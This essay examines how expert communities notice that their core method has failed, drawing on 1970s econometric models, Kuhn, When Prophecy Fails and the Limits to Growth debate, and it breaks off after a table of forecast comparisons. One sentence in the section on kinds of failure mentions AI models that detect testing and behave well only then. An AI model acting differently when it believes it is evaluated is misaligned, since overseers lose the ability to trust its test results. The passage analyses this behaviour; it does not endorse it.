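# How confident expert communities detect that their core method has stopped working

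## What it means for a method to stop working, and why its users may be slow to see it

In the late 1960s, economists in the United States relied on large statistical models of the economy, made up of equations with coefficients estimated from past data. According to these models, the country could keep unemployment at 4 percent if it accepted 4 percent annual inflation, and many economists urged the government to do so. In the 1970s, inflation passed 10 percent while unemployment climbed to its highest level since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent, two critics of the models, called this "econometric failure on a grand scale" in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*. The prediction was plainly wrong, though defenders of the models interpreted the decade differently.

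A community of experts usually has a core method, the procedure it relies on for its main results and trains newcomers to use. For many macroeconomic forecasters of that period, it was the large econometric model. A signal is evidence, available to insiders at the time, that the core method is doing worse than its users claim. Signals can come early. Lucas and Sargent noted that much of the critical work on the models was well advanced before the 1970s, and that some of it came from economists sympathetic to the models. The failed forecast is therefore less puzzling than the fact that so few people acted on criticism that was already in print.

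### Four kinds of failure

"Stopped working" can describe four quite different situations.

A method may stop working because the world has changed. If it was built on one period's data, it depends on that period's relationships, which can shift. Economists call this structural change and look for it by checking whether coefficients differ between periods. Lucas and Sargent reported that when statisticians split the historical record and tested whether the big models' coefficients had stayed the same, they "invariably" found major shifts. The model-builders were already dealing with the effects by routinely using add-factors, which are corrections that a forecaster adds by hand to an equation to bring its output back into line.

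A method may also never have worked, and owe its reputation to something other than results. In *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (1978), Armstrong surveyed 21 specialists, and 95 percent believed econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts than rival methods. Armstrong then reviewed the published comparisons of real forecasts and found none in which the econometric method was better by a statistically significant margin. Many of those comparisons were too small to settle the question, so they are stronger evidence that the reputation was unearned than that the method was useless.

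A sound method can also fail because people use it outside its range. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) gives an example from the 1770s in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Chemists' standard test for the "goodness" of air was to mix two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water and measure what remained. The test worked on every gas its inventors knew, since ordinary air left one volume and any other gas left more. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both applied it to what we now call oxygen, got a residue close to one volume, and took the gas for a kind of air. Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide only much later, partly by accident, and found that almost nothing remained.

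Lucas and Sargent had a similar complaint about the economic models. An economist can forecast next quarter as long as past patterns continue. To predict the effects of a new policy, the economist must know which relationships will stay fixed once the policy changes. Many will not, because workers and firms revise their expectations of wages, taxes and prices. The models assumed that their equations would stay fixed, and when that assumption fails, their results are worthless for judging policy, even though they may still forecast the next few months tolerably well.

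The last possibility is that the measure of success no longer shows whether the method works. Econometricians were reassured when a model closely fitted the data they had used to build it. But Lucas and Sargent pointed out that newer models with very different policy implications fitted about as well, so a close fit was not a reason to trust a model's policy advice. Post-sample error, a model's error on data not used to build or fit it, is a harder test. An ex ante forecast uses only what was known before the event, while an ex post forecast is run afterwards with the true values of the model's outside inputs filled in. A model can have a good ex post record and still make poor ex ante forecasts, which are the ones a planner has to act on. AI researchers face a similar problem with evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.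 If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its test scores are little evidence of how it behaves in use.

People can describe the same episode in more than one of these ways, and what they do next depends on the description they choose. Anyone who thinks the economy changed in the 1970s can re-estimate the models' coefficients and keep using them. Lucas and Sargent thought the models had never captured relationships that would survive a change of policy, and that no modification then under way would help.

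### Ordinary error, and two ways to be wrong about it

Even the best methods make errors. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. Kuhn recounts in *The Response to Crisis* (1962) that the majority was right, because in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the calculation. Physicists were just as patient with a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, but better calculation never removed it. It disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

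Insiders cannot tell from an error's size or age whether it marks a real limit of their method. The error in the moon's perigee was very large and lasted two generations, but it was a false alarm, meaning a signal of failure from a method that still works. Mercury's error was tiny and marked a real limit of the theory.

A community can therefore make two mistakes. It can hold on to a broken method too long or give up a working one too early, and any rule that guards against one mistake makes the other more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* contrasts Kuhn with the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought a single reproducible anomaly was enough to reject a theory. Kuhn thought no science could work that way, because there are always some discrepancies and a scientist who stopped to examine each one would rarely finish anything.

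The results of attempts to fix the errors may be more useful evidence. By the sixteenth century, astronomers who followed Ptolemy's earth-centred model could remove any given discrepancy by adjusting the system of circles on which the planets moved. But according to Kuhn, a correction in one place tended to produce an error in another, and the system grew complicated much faster than it grew accurate. Chemists who believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston had to explain why metals gain weight when roasted. They suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, or that fire particles took its place. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as chemists working on gases.

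It is easy to judge these cases with hindsight. Ptolemy's system predicted planetary positions as well as Copernicus's did, so an astronomer who compared the two on accuracy alone would have had no reason to switch.

### Why the users are slow

Kuhn's own explanation starts with training. A mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, instruments and model solutions that students learn by solving problems with them. Most research consists of solving puzzles that the paradigm supplies, and a researcher who fails to solve one blames the attempt before blaming the tools. An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm led people to expect. Researchers usually set anomalies aside or explain them away. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when anomalies accumulate in areas the field cares about, a state Kuhn calls a crisis.

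Kuhn illustrated the first stage with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed twenty-eight people playing cards for very short, gradually lengthening moments. Some of the cards were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At first nearly everyone named these as ordinary cards without hesitation. With longer exposures people became uneasy, and most eventually saw what was wrong. But even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognise a normal card, they still misidentified more than 10 percent of the odd ones. Kuhn offered this as a schema for discovery and left open whether it was more than a metaphor. Even a larger laboratory experiment would not show how a profession behaves over a decade.

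Kuhn saw value in researchers' resistance to giving up a paradigm. It keeps them from being distracted by every stray result, and a detailed paradigm lets them predict results precisely enough to notice when something is off. On this view, persistence is often reasonable. For example, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee for about sixty years, until Clairaut showed in 1750 that the error was in the mathematics and not in the theory.

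*Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) challenges that defence, arguing that Kuhn, Popper and successors such as Imre Lakatos gave too little thought to the opportunity cost of ignoring a refuting result, and that accounts drawn from the hard sciences may not fit psychology. The objection is stronger for forecasters and planners. Eighteenth-century physicists could set aside the problem of the moon's motion for a while and work on something else, but a finance ministry that relies on a faulty model acts on it in every budget.

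A less flattering explanation is selective attention, and Armstrong collected the psychological evidence for it. In Peter Wason's experiments, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing further triples. They mostly proposed triples that fitted the rule they already had in mind, and when the experimenter told them that rule was wrong, most kept it and reworded it. Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper with identical methods but different results. Reviewers whose version supported the field's accepted hypothesis called the study sound, while those whose version contradicted it found fault with the same methods. In Armstrong's own survey, two respondents who rated their expertise highly and were among the most confident that econometric forecasts were superior said they knew of no empirical evidence on the question. The psychologist Philip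 Tetlock later studied how experts defend forecasts that have failed.

Armstrong's case is weakest in its example of a scientific community suppressing a new idea. He chose Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that Venus had passed close to the earth within recorded history, and the astronomers who dismissed him were right. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a profession is ignoring good evidence or nonsense.

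Careers and clients also discourage experts from questioning their method. Armstrong argued that scientists earn recognition by championing a particular approach, which gives them a reason to avoid evidence against it. Some of the experts in his survey also worked for firms that sold econometric forecasts and advertised their accuracy. His argument rests on motive, and he did not measure whether the people with most to lose were slower to change their minds. Incentives can also encourage experts to challenge a method, since a young economist could make a name by overturning the big models.

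Users may also stick with a failing method because they have nothing better. Kuhn argued that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it. Otherwise, in his account, a crisis ends when the old methods finally solve the problem or the field leaves it for a later generation. Lucas and Sargent admitted that their side had not yet built a successful model as detailed as the large ones they criticized. An official who needed a figure for next year's tax revenue could not get it from their critique.

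For forecasters, however, this excuse is weaker than it sounds, because they always have a naive benchmark, meaning a forecast or result from a simple rule that uses none of the method's theory, such as "same as last year". The benchmark explains nothing, but if the core method cannot beat it, forecasters already have an alternative.

### Doubling down: *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known account of people clinging to a refuted belief comes from a study of a flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that spacemen would rescue the faithful. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no flood came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness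 had saved the world, and that members who had shunned publicity began to seek converts. Festinger developed this into the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. They may relieve it by defending the belief more strongly.

The story has not held up well. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes. The group had been recruiting for months before December. According to the book, none of the fifty or so editors who received the group's first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman, which the researchers counted as part of a period of little outreach. When she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half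 on December 18, they presented it as a sign of new zeal.

The observers had also steered events. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the world's reprieve only after he said this. The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a physical rescue, and she did not defend the prophecy in the two dozen volumes of her later teachings. Kelly concedes that members kept up the belief for some days, and that he found no formal recantation by Charles and Lillian Laughead, her chief followers. He also charges that the researchers misrepresented the case on purpose. That charge rests on his reading of their notes, though the contrast between the notes and the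 book is hard to explain innocently.

The case does not seem to have been an exception. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, reviewed other groups and concluded that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because of survivorship bias, since groups that outlive their prophecies are easier to find and study. Histories of stubborn experts may be biased in a similar way, because a profession that quietly drops a bad method leaves little to write about.

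Defenders of dissonance theory have a fair reply. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in a post that QOSHE carried as *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), point out that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments and never predicted that doubling down always happens or lasts. In one of those experiments, Christians who accepted as true an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then professed more strongly that he was. A large replication in 2024 gave a mixed result, and researchers still argue over its design. Even if these findings all hold, they concern individuals over short periods and do not show that a whole profession will defend a failed method for years.

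The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a different objection, telling The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, whatever they did with the prophecy. Kelly replies in effect that by Festinger's own standard only belief in the specific prophecy counts. But Gulyas's version, in which people drop the forecast and keep the framework that produced it, may be the closer parallel for experts. Lucas and Sargent observed this among economists and thought it unsurprising, because a theory is always broader than any one set of equations and its users can hope that the next set will do better.

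A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, concluded that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team is the best example of doubling down in the affair.

A community that wants to catch a failing method early has several questions to answer. Did its members say beforehand what would count as failure? Does the method beat a naive benchmark? Does it need more and more repairs? Could bad luck alone explain its errors? When the experts agree, is it because they are accurate? Do good test results carry over to real use? And has the community decided in advance what result would oblige it to review the method or stop using it?

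## Stating in advance what would count as failure: The Limits to Growth

The simplest way to expose a failing method is to write down, before the data arrive, which observation by which date would count against it. Anyone can then check whether it occurred. Without that record, the method's users can say afterwards that a bad result was never a test, and its opponents can hold it to claims nobody made. Both happened in the long argument over World3, a computer model of the world.

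The Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy industrialists, scientists and economists, commissioned the model from a team led by Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". The book sold ten million copies, and people still disagree about whether its model has failed.

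### How World3 works

World3 is a product of system dynamics, a way of modelling that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had developed for companies and cities. Forrester sketched a first world model in 1970, on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting, and Meadows's team expanded it. The basic ingredients are stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of people, the value of factories or the ore left in the ground. Flows such as births, investment and mining change it. For each step of simulated time the computer calculates

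new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

The flows in turn depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. Some of the goods factories make are new machines, so the larger industry gets, the more it grows each year. Other loops hold growth back. If population rises faster than food production, each person has less to eat and more people die. Many of these effects arrive late. A population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller, because so many of its members are young, and some pollutants take years to reach the people they harm. These delays can let the simulated world grow well past what it can sustain before anything slows it down.

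A columnist rewrote the program line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) and found about 150 equations. Of these, 12 are for stocks, 21 are for flows, and the rest link one part of the model to another. The team had to supply more than 400 numbers, some from data and some from judgement.

Many of the model's links are curves that the team drew by hand. For example, there was very little evidence on how global pollution shortens lives, so Meadows and colleagues sketched several plausible curves, ran the model with each, and found that the choice did not greatly change its overall behaviour. They kept a curve they considered conservative, in which ten times the pollution of 1970 has almost no effect on life expectancy and a hundred times has a large effect. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty about one curve, but it could not show what would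 happen if several guesses were wrong in the same direction or if the model left out a link.

In the book's main scenario, the standard run, the world goes on working as it had since 1900 and starts in 1970 with enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry grows until the easily mined resources are gone. It then has to put more and more of its capital into obtaining what is left, until investment no longer replaces the machinery that wears out. Output collapses, farms lose their fertiliser and fuel, and population later falls. Meadows and colleagues next added technological improvements to the model, one after another, to try to prevent the collapse.

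| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and industry pollutes a quarter as much per unit of output | Food shortage |
| The same, and farmland yields twice as much | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
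| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution, before 2100 |

All of these rescues fail for much the same reason. Each improvement happens once, while industry keeps growing exponentially and eventually outgrows it. *The Limits to Growth* did report runs that avoided collapse, but in those the simulated society deliberately held its population and capital constant (Hecox, 1976, *Limits to Growth Revisited*).

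### How long a resource lasts

The book's treatment of minerals uses the same reasoning in a form that anyone can check. Let s be the number of years that known reserves would last at today's rate of use, and let r be the rate at which use grows. If people use one unit this year, the reserves amount to s units. Use after t years has grown to e^(rt), and total use up to then is (e^(rt) − 1)/r. The reserves run out when that total equals s, which gives

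t = ln(rs + 1)/r

Meadows and colleagues took their chromium figures from the US Bureau of Mines. Known reserves were 775 million tons, mines produced 1.85 million tons a year, and use was growing by 2.6 percent a year (r). At constant use, the reserves would last about 420 years (s). With use growing, they would last t = ln(rs + 1)/r = ln(11.9)/0.026, or 95 years. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, only 59 years longer.

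The formula is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the size of the reserves. If use grew by 1 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, the original reserves would last 165 years, which is longer than five times as much ore would last at the faster rate. The formula also treats reserves as fixed. In practice, "known reserves" are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they increase as companies explore and improve their methods. *The Limits to Growth* recognised that the formula was crude and included a more detailed model of chromium. In that model, rising costs led people to use less chromium and switch to other metals, and the supply lasted 125 years, or 145 with double the reserves.

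Gold had the shortest life in the book's table. Known reserves would last 11 years at the 1970 rate of use, 9 years if use kept growing, and 29 years with five times the reserves. All those dates have passed, and companies still mine gold. Turner (2014), an Australian researcher who defends the book, argues that this is not a failed prediction, and that three economists who reviewed the book for the New York Times in 1972 were wrong to claim that it predicted the exhaustion of many resources by about 1990. The figures depended on fixed reserves and steady growth in use, and The Limits to Growth warned that real availability would depend on much more. But it also described the index as giving the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued, so the reviewers' mistake is easy to understand.

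### Which assumptions produce the collapse

American Scientist's columnist thought the most carefully argued rebuttal was *Models of Doom* (1973), by Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex. The MIT team had allowed technology to improve in a single large step. *Models of Doom* instead let the supply of usable resources and the control of pollution improve by a small percentage every year. As long as these improvements together outpaced the growth in consumption and pollution, collapse was postponed indefinitely.

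The MIT team replied in the same volume. Its case against the Sussex change was already in *The Limits to Growth*, where Meadows and colleagues argued that no technology comes spontaneously or free of charge. New methods need capital, take time to spread and have side effects, so a modeller cannot assume that they will keep arriving at a steady rate. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, because the MIT team's assumption that progress would come in single steps was as unproven as the Sussex group's assumption that it would continue for a century.

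William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier model in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973). He objected that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data, and showed that simple changes to the assumptions about population, technology or substitution could completely alter its behaviour. He pointed out, for example, that births rise with living standards in one of Forrester's curves, while in real countries they fall. Forrester replied that the curve described the effect of living standards with everything else held constant, while the figures for real countries mixed that effect with several others. When the whole model ran, birth rates did fall as incomes rose. Forrester's reply ran to 21 pages, according to Bardi's sympathetic history, *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011).

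Forrester's objection about the birth rate was reasonable, since an equation can look absurd in isolation and still work within a feedback model. Turner makes the same objection to Nordhaus's second critique, written two decades later. But the objection does not apply to Nordhaus's finding about sensitivity, which came from running the whole model.

For that second attack, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, set up a much smaller model that makes the disagreement easier to see. Output Y depends on technology H, labour L, natural resources R, land T and capital K:

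Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

The exponents are each input's share of income. Suppose that land is fixed, that capital grows in step with output, that population grows at rate n, and that people use up a constant fraction m of the remaining resources each year, so that resource use shrinks at rate m. If technology improves at rate h, output per person grows at

(h − 0.2n − 0.1m)/0.8

If n and m are both 1 percent, living standards rise forever as long as technology improves by more than 0.3 percent a year, and fall forever if it doesn't improve at all.

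The optimists' apparently comfortable margin depends on the exponents staying fixed, which requires that people can easily replace scarce resources with labour and capital. Nordhaus pointed out that when replacement is harder, the exponent on the slowest-growing input, here resources, rises towards one. In the long run output then grows at only h − m, and technology has to improve by more than 2 percent a year to keep living standards rising.

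The collapse therefore depends on the assumption that technology and substitution will not keep pace with growth. If that assumption failed, the method's results would be worthless for their purpose. A good match with the years 1900 to 1970 could not test it, because resources were still plentiful. In the standard run, 95 percent of the 1900 resource stock remained in 1970.

### Were the runs predictions?

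Meadows and colleagues insisted that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the dates vague so that readers would attend to the general pattern. They used the comparison of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that it will come down, but predicting when and where requires precise information about the throw. They also wrote that each graph was valid only up to the point where growth ended, since people would surely change their behaviour during a collapse.

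The Limits to Growth also predicts that, without major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which means by around 2072. The condition makes this a weak test. Governments have since passed pollution laws and people have smaller families, and a defender could count either as a major change. The book also forecast a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. Both changed, so that forecast has already lapsed without being shown right or wrong.

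Warnings are also hard to test. If the world avoids a collapse, it may have heeded the warning, or the warning may have been wrong. The historian Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth*, declined to judge the book's accuracy, partly because forecasts prompt people to act and the book was meant to prevent what it described.

Defenders think critics exploited confusion over whether the book made forecasts. Drew Jones, who builds climate models for policymakers, told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*Dire Warning*) that an easy way to dismiss the book was to "call it a forecast, label it wrong". But the modellers wanted governments to act on their results. Forrester told a congressional committee that investment in industry and food production should be cut back to slow population growth. A government that followed this advice would be relying on the model to be right about the future,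 even if the modellers didn't call its graphs forecasts. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a critique published by the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable the model was.

A usable failure condition also needs a quantity that somebody measures, and World3 has few of these. It lumps coal, iron and diamonds into one resource and pesticides and nuclear waste into one pollutant. Even with the computer program in front of them, two experts could not agree on what industrial output, one of its main outputs, measured. *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 update, proposed a stable world in which industrial output of $350 per person would provide the comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus pointed out that income per person in rich countries was about $20,000. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars.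 Nordhaus calculated that this reduced the error from a factor of 58 to a factor of 11, and the model contained no variable for consumer goods.

*The Limits to Growth* could have included a better test in 1972, one that did not require waiting for the collapse. In the standard run, industry has to devote a growing share of its capital to obtaining resources before output peaks. The book could have stated how large that share should be by a given year, and economists could then have checked the prediction against mining and energy investment. A share that stayed flat would have counted against the resource part of the model decades before the peak was due.

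### What the data can tell apart

Nordhaus extracted dates from the 1992 version. In its baseline run, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next thirty years, and industrial output per person peaks around 2010. The world now produces more food per person than in 1994 and more industrial goods per person than in 2010, so the run has failed as a forecast. Meadows and colleagues had already written in 1972 that the exact timing of events in the model was not meaningful. That caveat reasonably covers errors of a few years, but a model that can be any number of years late is very hard to refute.

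Other comparisons have been more favourable to World3. Turner (2008) compared data for 1970 to 2000 with the original scenarios and found that the data matched the standard run well, and the runs with advanced technology or deliberate stabilisation much less well. He also corrected the common but mistaken belief that the book had predicted a collapse by 2000.

Gaya Herrington later repeated the exercise in *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022), using newer data and the 2004 version of the model. She tested four scenarios: business as usual, business as usual with more resources, comprehensive technology and a stabilised world. She measured how far each scenario differed from the data in level, in rate of change and on average over the whole period. This time the closest matches were business as usual with more resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and comprehensive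 technology, which ends in a milder decline. Turner had found that the technology scenario fitted poorly. Because the two studies used different data and different versions of the model, their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to trust the ranking of scenarios.

The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because until growth stops, a world heading for collapse looks much like one that is not. Under the resource formula, if resource use grows by 2.6 percent a year in two worlds, one with a 250-year supply at the initial rate of use and the other with a 500-year supply, both use the same amount every year for 77 years, until the first runs out. In World3 the difference would show somewhat sooner, because costs rise as the stock shrinks. The Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* made the same objection to graphs of the real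 data, arguing that they fit slow growth or levelling off just as well as they fit *The Limits to Growth*. Those alternatives are in effect a naive benchmark, and the model deserves no credit for fitting the data only as well as they do.

Data from before 2020 could give very little indication of whether a collapse was coming, because even the standard run continues smoothly into the first decades of this century, as Purvis notes in an essay also called *The Limits to Growth*. Branderhorst (2020), the thesis behind Herrington's work, puts the end of rising welfare under business as usual at about 2020 and the start of collapse at about 2030. According to a commentary on Resilience, the standard run shows industrial output falling from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. The informative years are therefore those from about 2020 to 2040. The runs with more resources peak later,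 so continued growth in the 2030s would count against business as usual but would not rule out those runs.

A 2023 recalibration by Nebel and colleagues shows why someone should write down the dates now. They adjusted the model's constants to match recent data as closely as possible. The new version still overshoots and collapses, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later. Its predictions for future years are a forecast, unlike its fit to past data, but they will test the model only if nobody recalibrates it again before those years arrive.

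The choice of what to model may matter as much as the constants. *Limits to Growth Redux* describes a descendant of World3 that replaces the general resource with energy production and the general pollutant with climate change. Industrial output keeps growing until 2100 in every scenario, although on current energy trends the average cost of producing energy rises by half and the world warms by 2.4 to 2.7°C. Meadows and colleagues expected in 1972 that further revisions would not substantially alter their broad conclusions. This revision did alter them, though it is only one model and its treatment of climate damage is open to the same kind of challenge as their model.

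### The signals each side discounted

Some of the evidence against World3 was available almost at once. Hecox cites the economist Mahbub ul Haq, who wrote in 1972 that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures and that world population growth would begin to slow by about 1980. Growth did slow, and the population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, compared with the expected 7 billion mentioned in the book. For the 1992 version, the modellers lowered birth rates and the amount of resources needed per unit of output, because both had fallen. But as Nordhaus observed, they moved the resource curve down once and then held it fixed, so the model still did not allow for the continuing improvement that the data suggested.

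In an interview in Oltmans (1974), *On Growth*, Forrester said he felt much the same as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had complained that most of his reviewers misunderstood him or avoided the issues. Forrester was often right about his reviewers, which made it easier to overlook sound criticisms.

In a synopsis of their 30-year update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows later listed as a symptom of overshoot that 54 countries had long declines in income per person between 1990 and 2001. But World3 models only world averages, not individual countries, and average world income rose over those years. If the team had named its symptoms in 1972, it could not have chosen this one afterwards.

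The critics also ignored warning signs. Meadows and colleagues printed a graph of rising carbon dioxide and admitted that nobody knew how much the climate could take. At the book's launch, according to the Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023), Philip Abelson, the editor of Science, called pollution a "problem of poor housekeeping" that industry was already solving. Twenty years later Nordhaus conceded that economists had often played down both the older concerns about resources and the newer ones about the environment, and that it would be reckless to dismiss the environmental concerns out of hand. Critics who concentrated on whether the world would run out of metals were addressing the weakest part of the book.

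Many of them had also judged the model without seeing it. Hecox found that very few of the early critics had read even the popular book carefully. The modellers were partly to blame, because they launched the book with a public relations campaign and a symposium for 250 guests, but did not publish the full technical report for another two and a half years. Only a few groups, including the one at Sussex, saw drafts in time to check the equations.

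The optimists also did not say what would change their minds. The mid-1970s Resources essay *Limits to the Growth Debate* claimed that there were no global physical limits to growth "within a time frame susceptible to plausible foresight". This claim gives no date, so it is no easier to refute than the standard run.

By the end of the decade, several other groups had built world models, some expressly to refute the first. The modellers met at an international research institute near Vienna to review their work, and Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982) published the results with unusual candour in *Groping in the Dark*. The modellers agreed that population and physical capital could not grow for ever, that people's basic needs were going unmet for social and political reasons, not because of physical scarcity, and that nobody should expect precise predictions from a computer model of society.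 They also agreed that social and political forces would shape the future most but were the part their models represented least well. The editors listed inadequate testing among modellers' common faults, but the participants could not agree on how to test a model, how far ahead one could project, or what to do when crucial data were missing.

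## Comparing the method with a simple rule: econometric forecasts before stagflation

Economists can test their forecasts much sooner than the builders of World3 could, because a forecast of next quarter's output comes due within months. But the size of an error is hard to judge by itself. Missing national output by 1 percent is poor in a year when output barely moves but good in a year when it changes sharply. A naive benchmark, which is a forecasting rule with no economics in it, shows how hard the forecasting was. If the rule does as well as the model, the model's economics has not improved the forecast. Economists were making this comparison by 1951, long before the stagflation of the 1970s, when high inflation and high unemployment occurred together.

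### Inside a large econometric model

The Office of Business Economics (OBE), part of the US Department of Commerce, ran a typical large model. *Short- and Long-Term Simulations with the OBE Econometric Model* (Green, Liebenberg and Hirsch, 1972) describes a version with 56 equations, whose coefficients were estimated from past data. Each equation explains one quantity in terms of others. For example, business investment depends on output, interest rates and cash flow. Wages rise faster when unemployment is low, and prices follow labour costs. Together, the equations for consumer spending imply that an extra dollar of after-tax income raises spending by about 46 cents in the short run.

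The equations also depend on one another. For example, people's spending depends on their income, which comes from output that includes that spending. A computer must therefore find values that satisfy all the equations at once. It starts from a guess and recalculates each equation in turn until the values barely change, then uses the results as the starting point for the next quarter.

Government purchases, exports, population, tax rates and the central bank's lending rate come from outside the model, so the forecaster has to supply them. An ex ante forecast uses guesses for these values, and an ex post forecast uses the true ones.

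### The rules, and how to score them

The no-change rule forecasts that next quarter's figure will equal this quarter's. The same-change rule expects the latest change to happen again. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, preferred an autoregression, which forecasts a quantity from a weighted sum of its own past values, with weights chosen to fit past data. Michael McCarthy of the Wharton School, commenting on Cooper's paper, gave an example for real gross national product (GNP), the country's total output with inflation taken out:

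next quarter = 1.443 × this quarter − 0.4413 × last quarter + 1.6837

The figures are in billions of 1958 dollars. If GNP has just risen from 500 to 505, the no-change rule forecasts 505, the same-change rule 510, and the autoregression 509.7.

The autoregression is usually the hardest of the three to beat. The other two are autoregressions with particular weights, so if one of them were the best rule, fitting the autoregression would tend to produce those weights.

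The score for each contest is an error ratio, which is the model's typical error divided by the rule's. A ratio below 1 means the model did better, and a ratio of 0.5 means its typical error was half the rule's. The typical error can be the average miss, ignoring direction, or the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses.

### An early contest and two reactions to it

In 1951, the economist Carl Christ tested a model built by Lawrence Klein. According to Armstrong, the model beat the no-change rule six times and lost four times. The forecasts were ex post, which gave the model an advantage. The result is weak evidence in either direction, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38 percent of the time.

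Klein and Milton Friedman both discussed the paper and drew opposite conclusions. Klein objected that "a competent forecaster would have used an econometric model" far more efficiently than Christ had. Friedman predicted that more models along the same lines would "in due time, be judged failures". Klein may have been right about Christ's handling of the model, but a model's builder can say the same after any bad result. The objection would have carried more weight if Klein had written down beforehand how a competent forecaster should use the model.

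Friedman also argued more generally that an economist who tries enough versions of a model will eventually find one that fits past data, so a good fit may result from repeated attempts. Friedman therefore wanted models tested on new data, and Cooper adopted his argument.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. Christ found that simple rules beat two versions of an annual model by Klein and Arthur Goldberger. Daniel Suits found that a later version beat the same rules.

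### Seven models against an autoregression

Earlier comparisons of quarterly models had used their published forecasts, which covered different periods and relied on different data and outside inputs, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better model. To make the comparison fair, Cooper re-estimated seven models on the same data for 1949 to 1960, then used each to forecast the 20 quarters from 1961 to 1965, one quarter at a time. For each forecast, he gave the models the actual outside inputs and the actual figures for earlier quarters. He compared the results with those of an autoregression, which forecast each variable from its own past values over up to eight quarters.

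The table gives error ratios for GNP, calculated from Cooper's mean squared errors. The autoregression did better wherever the ratio is above 1.

| Model | Real GNP, 1949–60 (fitting period) | Real GNP, 1961–65 (new data) | GNP in current prices, 1961–65 (new data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fromm | 0.84 | 0.64 | 2.05 |
| Goldfeld | 4.21 | 1.59 | 2.62 |
| Liu | 1.01 | 1.72 | 2.82 |
| OBE | 1.11 | 2.25 | 2.65 |
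| Klein | 1.32 | 2.35 | 1.42 |
| Friend–Taubman | 1.59 | 2.76 | 3.78 |
| Wharton | 2.65 | 6.86 | 5.20 |

Only Gary Fromm's model beat the rule on real GNP, and no model beat it on GNP in current prices. On new data, six of the seven models had errors for real GNP more than 1.5 times as large as the rule's. Five of those six, all but Goldfeld's, had come much closer to the rule in the fitting period.

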